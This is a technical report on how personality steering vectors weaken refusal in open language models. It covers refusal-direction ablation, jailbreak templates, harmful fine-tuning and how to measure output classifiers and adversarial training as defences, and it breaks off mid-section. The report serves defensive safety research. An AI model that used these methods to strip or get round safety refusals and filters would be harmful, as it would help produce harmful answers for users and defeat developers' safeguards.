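# Output filtering and adversarial training as defences for personality-steered language models

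## What personality steering is and how it can cost safety

Personality steering changes the traits a language model expresses by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs. A developer can use it to make a chatbot more outgoing or more inventive without retraining it, but the same change can make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *PERSONA*, which presents one such steering method, and advised anyone deploying the method to use "additional output filtering or adversarial robustness techniques". Output filtering here means using an output classifier, a separate model that reads each answer and blocks those it scores as harmful. The main adversarial robustness technique is adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely on inputs or activations chosen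 to make it fail.

Feng and colleagues reasonably recommend output filtering and adversarial training, but they tested neither. They give no figures for how much harm either measure would stop or how many harmless answers it would block.

### Activations and the steering formula

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, that it updates through a stack of layers. This running list is the token's residual stream. As Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the list starts as a learned entry for the token. Each layer then adds two contributions to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model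 converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

Since every layer works by addition, whoever runs the model can add one more term by hand:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative α suppresses it, and α = 0 gives the unsteered baseline. Steering does not change the model's weights.

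The vector v comes from a contrast between texts. In the recipe that Feng and colleagues adopted, a strong language model first writes five pairs of opposing instructions for a trait (for carelessness, one instruction of each pair asks for careless answers and the other for careful ones) and forty questions likely to bring the trait out. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers record the residual stream during those answers, average it over each group and subtract:

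v = (mean activation on texts that show the trait) − (mean activation on texts that do not)

A toy model with three numbers per token shows the arithmetic. Suppose two careless answers give activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1), and two careful answers give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), with mean (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the careful mean from the careless mean gives v = (2, −1, −1). If a new prompt produces h = (1, 2, 0), steering at α = 1 changes it to (3, 1, −1), and steering at α = 2 changes it to (5, 0, −2). The arithmetic is the same in real models, but with thousands of numbers per token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model common in this research, uses 3,584.

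The choice of layer matters a lot. Feng and colleagues tried five of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers at α = 1 and got an average trait score of 71.4 out of 100 at layer 20, compared with 50.5 to 56.9 at the other four. For carelessness, the score was 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25.

The traits usually come from the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality along five dimensions. Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension. The table gives trait expression without steering and at α = 1, scored from 0 to 100 by GPT-4.1-mini.

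| Dimension | High end | Score | Low end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive | 63.3 → 88.4 | Consistent | 51.1 → 69.2 |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | 93.5 → 93.7 | Careless | 2.8 → 83.8 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | 45.4 → 85.0 | Solitary | 30.5 → 46.3 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | 90.8 → 95.9 | Self-interested | 7.7 → 12.6 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | 13.0 → 45.6 | Calm | 96.1 → 96.6 |

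Feng and colleagues attribute the small movement in "self-interested" to safety training, which they think makes models resist antisocial traits. That resistance is not dependable, since steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their vector for the same end of the scale produced a score of 4.75 out of 5 on a different questionnaire. Traits that sound harmless moved easily, and "inventive" and "careless" most raised the share of harmful requests answered.

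A deployed system may also change its vector from one reply to the next. In the dynamic version of the method, the model reads the user's message before each reply, picks a strength between −2 and 2 for each dimension, drops the small ones and adds up the rest. A safety test at one setting covers only that setting, so testers have to check a whole range of blends.

### How models learn to refuse

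Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and methods that reward the answers people prefer. For a harmful request, the example answer is a refusal.

OpenAI has moved away from refusal training for its own models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as teaching a model to either answer a prompt fully or decline it, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a safety score for the answer by a helpfulness score, so a partial answer that stays within policy can earn a high reward. The trait scores above and the experiments below on steering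 toward compliance, a data format or a persona come from open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whose standard safe response is a plain refusal. It is unknown how well these results carry over to frontier models trained in the newer way.

Inside a model, refusal leaves a trace that researchers can find with the same subtraction that yields a personality vector. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference. The result is the refusal direction. They found one in each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added it to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. To remove the direction they subtracted from every activation its component along r, the refusal direction scaled to length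 one:

h' = h − (r · h) r

With that component gone, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a single direction can still be used to control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for "this request is harmful" from the direction for refusing. They showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat its safety training, has suppressed the refusal. A defence that checks for the harmfulness signal might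 therefore work even when the model no longer acts on that signal.

### Why the first few words decide so much

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. One can split the probability of a whole answer accordingly:

P(answer | prompt) = P(first k tokens | prompt) × P(remaining tokens | prompt, first k tokens)

Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first factor. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Any model trained on ordinary text can finish a refusal. When the researchers instead began the safety-trained models' responses with some tokens of a harmful answer,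 the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for this shallowness. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training mainly changes the opening. They also showed that inserting a short harmful phrase in the middle of a long refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful. It is therefore a mistake to score an answer as safe because it starts with an apology.

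Steering acts on the activations from the first token of the answer onward, and refusal is weakest at the start. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) call the first factor in the formula the refusal gate. To test whether steering disturbs it, they compared next-token probabilities in steered and unsteered copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The largest differences were in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts. Their vectors pushed the models toward compliance or toward JSON, a data format. Neither is a personality trait, so extending the result to personality steering is an inference. The JSON result supports it, because a vector made only to improve formatting raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

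Xiong and colleagues describe a second effect, in which steering changes how the model represents the prompt. Suppose the model refuses when a harmfulness score w · h, for a fixed direction w, is high enough. Steering shifts that score by α(w · v). In the toy model above, take w = (0, 1, 0) and let the model refuse when the score is above 0.5. The unsteered score is 2. At α = 1 it falls to 1 and the model still refuses. At α = 2 it falls to 0 and the model complies, because the prompt now scores as harmless even though the refusal behaviour is intact.

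Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested something closer to personality by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward a "compliant" persona. Its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent or only partly harmful. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not restore refusals, but removing the persona component at layer 20 brought the rate back to 96.8%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but fails to express it. The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also injected the persona vector at layer 20, so removing it there largely cancels the steering before it can have any effect. Removing it at layer 22, after two layers have processed the steered activations, is a fairer test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, which supports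 their conclusion for this model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly but started from a refusal rate of only 69%.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign that writing out a chain of thought before answering helps reasoning models recover from a bad start. They tested four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier could predict from the activations at the first thinking token whether the model would end up refusing, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, so 0.5 is guessing.) The first fifth of the reasoning usually determined the outcome. However, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several partly aligned reasoning models, the tendency to refuse survives most of the reasoning and then drops sharply at the end.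 None of the models in either study had a personality vector added.

### Where each defence acts

Developers can add a defence at four points between the prompt and the delivered answer. First, a refusal check uses the prompt, an unsteered copy of the model or the activations to test whether the model should refuse. Second, adversarial training changes the model's weights. Third, developers can repair the steering vector, which is added at a chosen layer, or add it only on some prompts. Fourth, an output classifier checks what the model has written.

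| Place | Defence | What a user who holds the weights can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and its activations | Refusal check | Leave it out |
| Weights | Adversarial training | Fine-tune or edit the weights |
| Chosen layer | Repaired or conditional steering vector | Use another vector |
| Written answer | Output classifier | Leave it out |

Unlike the other defences, the output classifier does not depend on the steered model's activations, so a personality vector cannot disable it directly. It may still misjudge a steered model's text, since a careless or theatrical style could differ from the answers it was trained on. The early-token account suggests that adversarial training should focus most on the start of the answer and on any later point where a harmful continuation could begin.

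### Who controls the running model

In a hosted service, the provider runs the model, adds the steering vector and shows users only text. Xiong and colleagues studied this case, with an attacker who can rewrite a prompt as often as needed but cannot see the activations or change the vector. The provider can enforce all four defences, and can also lower α or switch the personality off. A company that downloads an open model and serves a steered version to its own customers is in the same position. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, with adversarial tests of the steered configuration before release and whenever the vector, the layers or the strength change.

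According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. That figure covers AI systems in general, but a steered model that has lost some of its tendency to refuse depends more on the filters around it.

In the other case, a user downloads the weights and steers the model themselves. This user chooses v and α, and can skip any program that sits outside the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls external filters valuable to release alongside a model but trivial to disable. Only a defence that changes the weights could persist, and even that is doubtful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its attack success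 rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Without further training or any examples of harmful answers, Arditi and colleagues edited the weights so that the model could no longer write to the refusal direction. Qwen 7B then gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 test requests.

A developer who releases weights therefore has to plan for steering vectors that nobody has built yet. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering, fine-tuning and model editing among the interventions that worst-case testing should cover, and it rates current off-the-shelf safeguards as typically failing across that range. The most promising result so far comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which researchers removed dangerous material from the training text before training. The resulting models resisted tampering more than ten times better than the best methods applied after training. A model that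 never learned the material should have less to reveal when a personality vector suppresses its refusals. Removing the material helps only with harms that depend on specialist knowledge, which a model does not need to write a threat or a defamatory article.

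## Measuring how much safety a personality setting removes

Nobody can tell whether a defence has restored safety without knowing how much safety the personality cost. Let A₀ be the attack success rate of the unsteered baseline, A₁ the rate with the personality on, and A₂ the rate with both the personality and the defence on. Then:

safety lost = A₁ − A₀

share recovered = (A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ − A₀)

One personality vector raised the rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.3% to 81.8%, a loss of 78.5 points. A defence that lowered the rate to 25% would recover 56.8 of those points, or 72%. The second formula is of little use when the loss is small. If steering adds only 4.5 points, a one-point error in A₂ changes the share recovered by more than a fifth.

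### A test procedure

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure worth copying. They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. The steps below follow their procedure, except that the last two measures in step 4 and all of step 5 are additions.

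1. Fix the unsteered baseline. Run the same weights at α = 0, with the same system prompt, decoding settings and judge as in every later run.
2. Vary the trait and the steering strength. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A blend of traits needs its own test.
3. Vary the attack. They sent each harmful request as it stood, then with a template that forbids apologies and refusals, then with one that makes the model open with a set sentence.
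4. Score each setting for harmful compliance, false refusals, trait expression and coherence.
5. Repeat the run with random vectors of the same length.

Step 3 made a large difference. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, but with the templates it often added more than 30. In the worst case, a vector that makes a model present itself as self-aware raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42% without a template and to 80% with one.

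Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, give another reason to include attacks. They set Big Five personalities by system prompt, not by steering, on seven open models. Plain harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under every personality, so a test without attacks would have shown no risk. With an attack that searches for a jailbreak using the model's token probabilities, a "conscientious" prompt raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. They built each attack against the model without a personality and then reused it. This holds the attack constant across personalities, but an attacker who tunes the attack against the model with its personality set could succeed more often.

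Step 4 guards against mistaking other effects for safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that a vector toward opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered attack success. On the Qwen models it also sharply raised the false refusal rate, so part of the gain came from a general tendency to refuse. Trait expression matters because a vector that has no effect will show no loss of safety. Coherence matters because incoherent output is useless, however the judge scores it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, scored trait expression, coherence and general knowledge at every strength, and checked some of the safety labels by hand.

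### Twenty-five personas, prompted and steered

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared steering with prompting on matched personalities. They wrote 25 personas in Big Five terms. Ten set a single dimension high or low, and ten combine dimensions, such as the "Conscientious Cooperator", who is high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Four represent the Dark Triad, with one each for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy and one that combines all three. The last is neutral.

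The researchers gave each persona to the models in up to three ways. The first was a system prompt of about 50 words, and the second added five harmless sample dialogues to that prompt. The third was steering with one vector per trait, built from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences and scaled to length one. On Llama-3.1-8B, they added the vector at each of eight layers and at every token. For a persona with several traits, they summed the trait vectors.

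Each model then received about 380 harmful prompts in eight areas, from medical advice to malware. Llama Guard 3, a classifier, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The study covers 5,568 judged conditions, each a combination of one persona, method, area and run, with up to 50 answers. That count overstates the independent evidence because the 4,800 prompted conditions are 1,600 settings run three times at temperature zero, where repeat runs barely differ. The researchers ran the 768 steered conditions once each.

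The table gives mean attack success rates in per cent. The neutral column shows results for the neutral persona under a system prompt, and the other columns show averages over the remaining 24 personas.

| Model | Neutral | System prompt | Prompt and dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
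| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Testing only prompted personas or only steering can miss the danger from the other. On Llama, tests of prompted personas alone would have missed most of the danger from steering. Steering Qwen3.5-27B showed no danger, although prompted personas got harmful answers from it 28.9% of the time. Averages can also hide the most harmful personas. Steering Qwen3.5-9B produced harmful answers 9.4% of the time on average, but 44.5% of the time with the "Competitive Achiever" persona.

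Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B are robust to steered personas, but the steering may have been too weak to change the models' personalities, which would fit the data equally well. They used α = 1 on all four models, although activations differ in size between models, and they checked the strength against trait expression only on Llama. On Gemma, every steered persona scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, close to the neutral 10.7%. Anyone who wants to steer these models would need to find a strength at which the trait shows and measure safety at that strength.

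### Why the cooperative persona failed on Llama

Li, Yang and colleagues tested the Conscientious Cooperator persona on Llama-3.1-8B. When they set the persona by system prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 3.8% of requests. When they set it by steering, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any persona on that model. The rate rose in all eight areas and reached 100% on violence. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted model refused politely, while the steered model called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began a numbered list of strategies.

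The researchers explain this geometrically. Steering shifts the activation along the refusal direction, just as it shifted the harmfulness score in the toy model. If the personality vector and the refusal direction are both scaled to length one, the shift is α times their cosine similarity, so a negative cosine means steering pushes the model away from refusal. Averaged over the eight steered layers on Llama, the cosines are −0.17 for conscientiousness, −0.16 for agreeableness, −0.12 for openness, −0.06 for extraversion and +0.07 for neuroticism. The Conscientious Cooperator adds the first two vectors, so at α = 1 the push at each layer averages about −0.33, roughly twice that of either trait alone. A system prompt describing the same character works through the meaning of its words, and a careful, kind character has good reason to refuse. Steering only moves the activations, and on Llama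 the direction for "organised and helpful" points partly away from refusal.

This account fits five of the single-trait results rather well. Steering toward high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness gave attack success rates of 81.0%, 77.2% and 72.3%. High extraversion gave 48.0%, and high neuroticism, the only trait that leans toward refusal, gave 8.7%.

This account fails for the opposite ends of the same traits. Steering toward low conscientiousness raised attack success from 3.3% to 29.5%, when it should have strengthened refusal because reversing a vector reverses its cosine. Low agreeableness gave 45.3% and low openness 40.7%. The "Stoic Conformist", which is low in openness, extraversion and neuroticism, reached 78.5%, even though the same arithmetic gives a small push toward refusal of about +0.1 per layer. All 24 steered personas on Llama did worse than the baseline. Li,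 Yang and colleagues call the account partial and specific to Llama, and note that combinations of traits do not behave linearly. The pattern suggests that much of the damage may come from pushing the activations hard, whatever the direction.

### The random-vector control

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even random steering directions can weaken refusal, so a test of a personality vector needs a random vector as a control.

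To run one, the tester draws several random vectors and adds them at the same layers and tokens as the personality vector, scaled to the same length. A persona that sums several traits needs longer random vectors. The conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors on Llama have a mean cosine of 0.44 with each other, so the length of their sum is

√(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.7

The harm due to the trait is the amount by which the personality vector's harm exceeds that of random vectors of the same length. *Persona Non Grata* has no random-vector control, so we don't know how much of the 81.8% comes from the conscientious and agreeable traits. This affects the choice of repair, because removing the part of a vector that opposes refusal cannot undo damage that any vector of that length would do.

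The neutral persona does not fill this gap. It scored 3.8% on Llama in the steering condition, but under the study's formula a persona with no high or low trait has no vector to add, so that figure is probably a second measurement of the unsteered rate.

### Checks on steering strength

Perhaps steering looked worse than prompting on Llama only because it was stronger. Li, Yang and colleagues ran two checks on this.

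In the first, they steered five personas at five strengths. Mean attack success rose from 11.3% at α = 0.25 to 54.8% at α = 1 and 70.2% at α = 2. At every strength, attacks succeeded at least as often against the Conscientious Cooperator as against the careless persona, although under prompting they succeeded more often against the careless one. Steering nearly reversed the personas' order under prompting, with a rank correlation of −0.9 at the two lowest strengths. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With only five personas, this result is suggestive at best. Across all 24, the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the prompted ranking does not predict the steered one on this model.

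The second check compared prompting and steering at similar levels of expressed personality. Llama answered 50 everyday questions under prompting and under steering at several strengths, and another model rated the personality in each answer. Averaged over three personas, the ratings for steering at α = 1 were closest to those for prompting. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at that strength.

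| Persona | System prompt | Steering at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Conscientious Cooperator | 3.8 | 81.8 |
| Dark Triad composite | 31.3 | 66.3 |

The match was looser for the Conscientious Cooperator than for the other personas, and α = 0.75 would have fit it slightly better. This is unlikely to change the result, because the Conscientious Cooperator was already the more dangerous of the two key personas at α = 0.5. The careless persona became safer under steering, so the check was not simply biased toward making steering look bad.

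Steering strength remains hard to compare between studies. Li, Yang and colleagues multiply α by a vector of length one and add it at eight layers. Feng and colleagues multiply α by the raw difference between two averages and add it at one layer. Both studies use the label α = 1, but for different amounts of steering.

### Two reasoning models

Reasoning models can still give harmful answers when assigned a personality, even though a chain of thought might let them notice that the personality is steering them towards harm. Li, Yang and colleagues tested ten of the personas on two open models of 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. When system prompts set the personas, DeepSeek gave harmful answers 21.5% of the time and QwQ 23.3%. Longer reasoning did not guarantee safer answers, since DeepSeek reasoned at greater length than QwQ but did not do much better.

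The two models responded differently to steering. At α = 4, four times the strength used on the other models, QwQ gave harmful answers 9.3% of the time, with little difference between personas. On DeepSeek, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 60.0% across personas, and the Conscientious Cooperator was again the worst. A smaller run at α = 1, with 160 answers from two personas, produced the same order, with rates of 51.2% for the Conscientious Cooperator and 33.8% for low conscientiousness.

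DeepSeek's neutral persona scored 28.8%, higher than the 21.7% average of the steered personas. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the high steering strength. But if the neutral persona adds no vector, 28.8% is DeepSeek's unsteered rate, and most of the steered personas made the model safer or less coherent. The score for low conscientiousness fell from 33.8% at α = 1 to 9.4% at α = 4, and the researchers think steering this strong may produce garbled text or refusals instead of usable answers. Stronger steering therefore does not always increase measured harm, and testing only the strongest setting can miss the most harmful one.

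The researchers also searched the chains of thought for key phrases. Phrases about rules and self-correction were more common in QwQ's chains than in DeepSeek's, even under steering. That might explain why QwQ held up better, but a phrase count on two models, neither close to today's frontier, is weak evidence.

### PERSONA's ten trait vectors

Feng and colleagues found much smaller effects on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They steered it at α = 1 with each of their ten vectors and tested it on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of these requests. "Inventive" raised the rate to 29.8% and "careless" to 29.1%, while "consistent" lowered it to 20.5% and "nervous" to 21.1%. None of the other six vectors moved the rate by more than 1.3 percentage points.

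These differences may be partly noise. Feng and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not name the judge. If they used each of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions once, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent rates near 25% is about 5 points, which is larger than any of the ten changes. Comparing results prompt by prompt could be more precise, but it requires the individual answers.

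The "self-interested" vector hardly made the model self-interested at α = 1, and even α = 2 only brought its trait score to 20.8 out of 100. Attack success rose by only 0.6 points, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training protecting the model, but this result is very little evidence of how a truly self-interested model would behave. A fair comparison would use a strength at which the trait shows, or a model on which the vector works.

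Feng and colleagues also argue that the traits that are easiest to induce are the ones that reduce safety, but their figures give little support for this. Across the ten vectors, the correlation between the gain in trait score and the change in attack success is about 0.4. It drops to about zero without "careless", which had by far the largest gain. The "nervous" vector induced its trait effectively and made the model safer.

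Baseline results also differ between studies. Park and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to the same model without any attack and recorded a success rate of 0%, against 25.3% for Feng and colleagues. In Zhong and Li's persona experiments, the same model refused only 69% of harmful prompts. The choice of requests, the judge and the decoding settings could each account for part of the spread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. A steered rate is meaningful when compared with a baseline measured in the same way, but not when compared with another study's steered rate.

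### Whether trait rankings carry over

If the same traits were dangerous on every model, a developer could avoid them and skip much of the testing. *Persona Non Grata* provides some support for this under prompting. The rank correlation of the personas between any two of its four standard models was 0.71 to 0.96, and careless personas were consistently among the worst.

Even so, the order depends on the attack. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the conscientious prompt raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate by 56 percentage points under one attack, 4 points under a second and not at all under a third. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On Llama-2-13B, their original "agreeable" prompt gave a rate of 6%, while ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

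The rankings mostly do not hold under steering. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for single traits. The first column of figures comes from Feng and colleagues, and the others from Li, Yang and colleagues. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Steered toward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trait | 25.3 | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
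| High openness | 29.8 | 81.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Low openness | 20.5 | 40.7 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| High conscientiousness | 24.9 | 77.2 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 29.1 | 29.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| High extraversion | 26.5 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Low extraversion | 24.0 | 62.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| High agreeableness | 24.1 | 72.3 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 25.9 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
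| High neuroticism | 21.1 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Low neuroticism | 25.0 | 62.5 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Carelessness was worse for safety than dependability on Qwen2.5-7B, but dependability was worse on Llama. Feng and colleagues expected dependability to have no effect on safety because their model was already dependable, but on Llama the dependability vector was among the most dangerous. Openness was the most consistent trait. High openness was worse for safety than low openness on all five models, though only slightly on Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also found that steering toward openness generally raised attack success.

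Across the full set of personas, the safety ranking under steering also varies between models. The Conscientious Cooperator was the worst steered persona on Llama and the safest on Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.5%. The published rates for the 24 steered personas give rank correlations with Llama of about 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.5-9B and −0.27 for Qwen3.5-27B. The statistical summary in *Persona Non Grata* lists 0.70 for Llama and Gemma under steering, which does not match the study's own per-persona rates. Those rates also need some caution, because "Calm Manipulator" and "Psychopathy" have different trait profiles but identical steered rates on all four models, as if they had received the same vector. On Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, the rates are also so close together that their order may mean nothing.

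A developer therefore has to test each vector on the model that will use it. Nobody has published a comparable trait ranking for a steered frontier model.

### When the answers are incoherent

Strong steering can turn a model's answers into nonsense, and judges score such answers differently. In *Persona Non Grata*, the steered Dark Triad composite sometimes produced disorganised text with harmful fragments, which Llama Guard 3 often labelled unsafe. The judge that Korznikov and colleagues used counts every incoherent answer as safe.

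Suppose a steered model gives 20 usable harmful answers, 30 refusals and 50 nonsensical answers that mention the harmful topic. A judge that counts the nonsense as harmful could report an attack success rate of 70%, while one that counts only the usable answers would report 20%. A defence that only made the model coherent again might seem to remove a lot of harm under the first rule and add some under the second.

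Li, Fastowski and colleagues give their judge a third label for incomprehensible answers, which keeps them out of the other two categories. Testers should report the share of incomprehensible answers separately at every steering strength. Li, Yang and colleagues say that the Conscientious Cooperator's harmful answers at α = 1 were coherent and on topic, so nonsense probably does not explain the 81.8%. However, they base this on reading examples, and counting the incoherent answers would settle the question.

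### Choosing benchmarks and judges for harm

A single benchmark covers only some kinds of harm. Gemma's average of 10.8% under steering included 32.5% on misinformation and 0.3% on bias, so a test of either alone would have produced a very different figure. Steering can even improve a model's safety score on one benchmark and worsen it on another, as happened with every model that Tang and colleagues trained with sycophancy vectors.

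Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, cast a wider net, with 17 datasets covering harmful requests, bias, hallucination, flattery, moral judgment and more. They steer a model toward one goal and summarise what happens on all the datasets unrelated to it:

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If scores on three datasets stay the same and the score on a fourth falls by 20 points, the root-mean-square change is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring removes the sign, so a 20-point improvement would give the same figure. Testers can use this figure to spot side effects, but not to determine whether the model became less safe. In one experiment, steering meant to reduce hallucination left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken, which a hallucination benchmark alone would not have revealed.

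A reasonable test set includes at least one set of plain harmful requests, one set with jailbreaks, and enough subject areas to report results for each separately. JailbreakBench usefully includes matched harmless requests. HarmBench provides a trained classifier, and StrongREJECT provides a scoring rubric for a language model to apply, so using both gives two judges that work differently.

The judge needs to be checked against human labels. For *Persona Non Grata*, three people labelled 100 answers and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This shows agreement among the labellers, not between them and Llama Guard 3, though Li, Yang and colleagues take it as validation of the classifier. They also compared Llama Guard 3 with two other classifiers on 1,500 answers and found that it matched the majority of the three 90.5% of the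 time. Since Llama Guard 3 was one of the three, it could differ from the majority only when both of the others disagreed with it. An error rate near 10% could not produce the gap between 17.3% and 61.8% on Llama, but it could easily hide changes as small as those Feng and colleagues measured.

### Grading a filter with its own classifier

Llama Guard 3 can also serve as an output classifier, but adding it as a defence to the *Persona Non Grata* set-up could make the measurement misleading. If the same classifier blocks answers and then counts the harmful ones that remain, the count will be zero, because it has already blocked every answer it labels harmful.

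Suppose a steered model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are harmful. The classifier flags 540 of the harmful answers and 20 of the harmless ones.

| | Measured by the filter itself | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before filtering | 56% | 60% |
| Harmful answers delivered after filtering | 0% | 6% |
| Harmless answers blocked | 0% | 5% |

The filter appears perfect when its own classifier judges the results, even though 60 harmful answers reached users and 20 harmless ones were blocked. A newer version of that classifier is also a poor judge, since it may share the old one's training data and blind spots. The same error can occur earlier, when a developer chooses the steering strength or training examples using scores from the classifier that will later grade the result.

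A developer who filters with Llama Guard 3 should use an unrelated classifier to judge the answers. Li, Yang and colleagues compared two classifiers with Llama Guard 3. Google's ShieldGemma agreed with it less than the other did, with a kappa of 0.61, so ShieldGemma is more likely to flag harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 misses. People should also label random samples of the answers the filter let through and those it blocked, because the two classifiers may still make some of the same mistakes.

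## Screening the steered model's answers with a classifier

An output classifier is the simplest defence to install because a developer can add one without changing the steered model. A classifier's recall is the share of harmful answers it catches. Researchers have mostly measured these classifiers on unsteered models or prepared sets of answers, so applying the results to a personality-steered model is an inference.

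### How an output classifier works

Some classifiers read only the answer, and others also read the prompt. The prompt often matters because an answer such as "Take four, then two more an hour later" could be advice about vitamins or about an overdose.

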